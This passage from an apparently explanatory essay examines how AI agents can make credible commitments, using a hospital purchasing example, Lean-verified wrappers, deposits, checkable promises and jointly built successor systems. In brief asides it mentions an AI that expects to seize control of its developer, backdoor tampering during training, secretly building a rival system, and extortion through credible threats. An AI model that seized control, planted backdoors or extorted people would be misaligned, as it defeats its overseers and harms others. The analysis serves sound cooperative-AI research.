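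The model's own promises have similar problems. It may make a deal in one conversation and not remember it in the next. Redwood Research's preferred solution is to train the model on documents about the deal. But this changes the weights, so the model that has to keep the promise has a different hash from the one that made it. *A taxonomy of barriers* distinguishes help that people can check at once, such as evidence of harmful goals, from promises they can check only later, such as not trying to seize power. It recommends deals that both sides can complete soon, which leaves less time for either side to change.

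### A wrapper that every agent passes through

In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras has each agent declare whether it will cooperate, and a shared program, the wrapper, enforces the declaration, so the agents don't need to understand one another. The theorems cover Stag Hunts, games in which both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who doubts the other may prefer to defect. For example, each player might get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

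With the wrapper, declaring "cooperate" is never worse than declaring "defect", and sometimes better. For example, a simple wrapper makes both players cooperate if both declare "cooperate", and otherwise makes both defect. Declaring "cooperate" then gives a player a payoff of 4 if the other player also declares it and 2 if not, while declaring "defect" always gives 2. Ondras proved the result in Lean, including a version for any number of players.

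The wrapper secures the behaviour claim by making agents do what they declared. The exclusivity claim remains an assumption, since York could declare "cooperate" and then cancel by telephone. The guarantee also depends on the real wrapper running and staying in place, and on true reports from a component called a trusted oracle. Ondras states the assumption about the oracle and gives an example of an oracle that violates it, but only sketches how hardware attestation might fit in.

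A proof in Lean can't fill this gap. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents' memory, notes that Lean checks the formal statements in its proofs but not whether they match the deployed system. Duclaux and colleagues also checked their game theory in Lean, using only its three standard axioms, but their theorems are about submitted programs, not servers. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for them and found seven ways to make Rocq, a similar tool, accept a false theorem. He found no such error in Lean's official checker.

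### Deposits

York could instead put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a similar kind of collateral. The hospitals could use a legal contract or a smart contract, which pays out automatically. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists both as ways to enforce joint commitments.

Let g be York's gain from breaking the promise, D the deposit, and q the probability that York loses the deposit if it does. A York that cares only about money will keep the promise if

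qD ≥ g.

With the rival supplier's offer, York would save $1,500 by cancelling. If the manufacturer always reports a cancellation, a $1,500 deposit is enough. If Leeds finds out only half the time, York has to deposit $3,000, and if Leeds finds out only 1 per cent of the time, York has to deposit $150,000.

A deposit doesn't establish any of the four claims about York's program, but it makes them matter less, because York loses the money whichever program or employee cancels. A deposit works only if someone can observe the breach and report it honestly. A smart contract can't detect pumps or cancelled orders, so it depends on the manufacturer's report. If Leeds receives the deposit and it is larger than Leeds's loss, Leeds would also profit from a false report. A deposit stops working when breaking the promise would give York the power to take it back. An AI system that expects to seize control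 of its developer has no reason to worry about losing money the developer holds in escrow.

Deposits can also make threats credible. York could threaten to cancel unless Leeds pays part of York's bill, and put down $10,000 that it forfeits if it doesn't follow through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

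### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that can be checked by watching what the players do, without knowing how they decide. They consider being able to check promises this way almost necessary for any outside enforcement, whether through reputation or the courts.

In the main example, two countries dispute part of a newly ice-free seaway. Each can announce a claim or send its navy. The countries agree to choose secretly in a practice round, then carry out a real outcome that depends on those choices and a public lottery. The table lists the first country's payoff first in each pair.

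| Choices | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The agreement is better because one country can take the whole seaway while the other makes only a diplomatic claim. Their payoffs are then 8 and −1, a higher total than they would otherwise reach. In the second row, a lottery gives the first country the seaway two thirds of the time and the second country the rest, for average payoffs of 5 and 2. If both choose their navies, they still go to war half the time. Keeping that outcome bad preserves the incentives of the original game, since every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. (The paper's table has −5.5 in the last case, which doesn't fit this formula.) If the countries choose as they would have without the agreement, neither is worse off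 in any case, and at least one is better off.

The scheme needs none of the four claims, because each country can see whether the other sends ships after the lottery. It assumes that breaches are visible and that someone will punish them. York's order meets the first condition because the manufacturer keeps records. But if someone broke a promise not to train a model on Leeds's patient data, Leeds might see no sign of it. Checking afterwards also can't undo the harm, so Leeds would still need compensation for the lost discount.

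### A jointly built successor

Two AI systems that distrust each other could build a third one together, in a place both can observe, and let it act for both. Its goals would be a compromise they negotiate in advance. States do something similar when they found an international organisation and give it staff and money.

This helps with the identity claim, because both sides watch the builders load the program. It can also secure persistence if every update needs both sides' approval. The two sides could also generate the random numbers for the program's training together. This would prevent the kind of tampering described in Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem, as long as both sides also check the rest of the training.

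The behaviour claim is still an assumption, because to confirm it both sides would have to know that training gave the successor the goals they agreed on. The exclusivity claim is also an assumption. Just as countries founded the United Nations without having to give up their armies, either side could keep its original system running or secretly build another that works against the successor.

The successor is more useful if both sides give it the resources that the agreement depends on. The hospitals could set up a joint purchasing agent on Monday and pay it the full price of their pumps. York's other agents could then no longer cancel the order or get the money back. But if York needed that money for an emergency on Thursday, it would have to ask Leeds.
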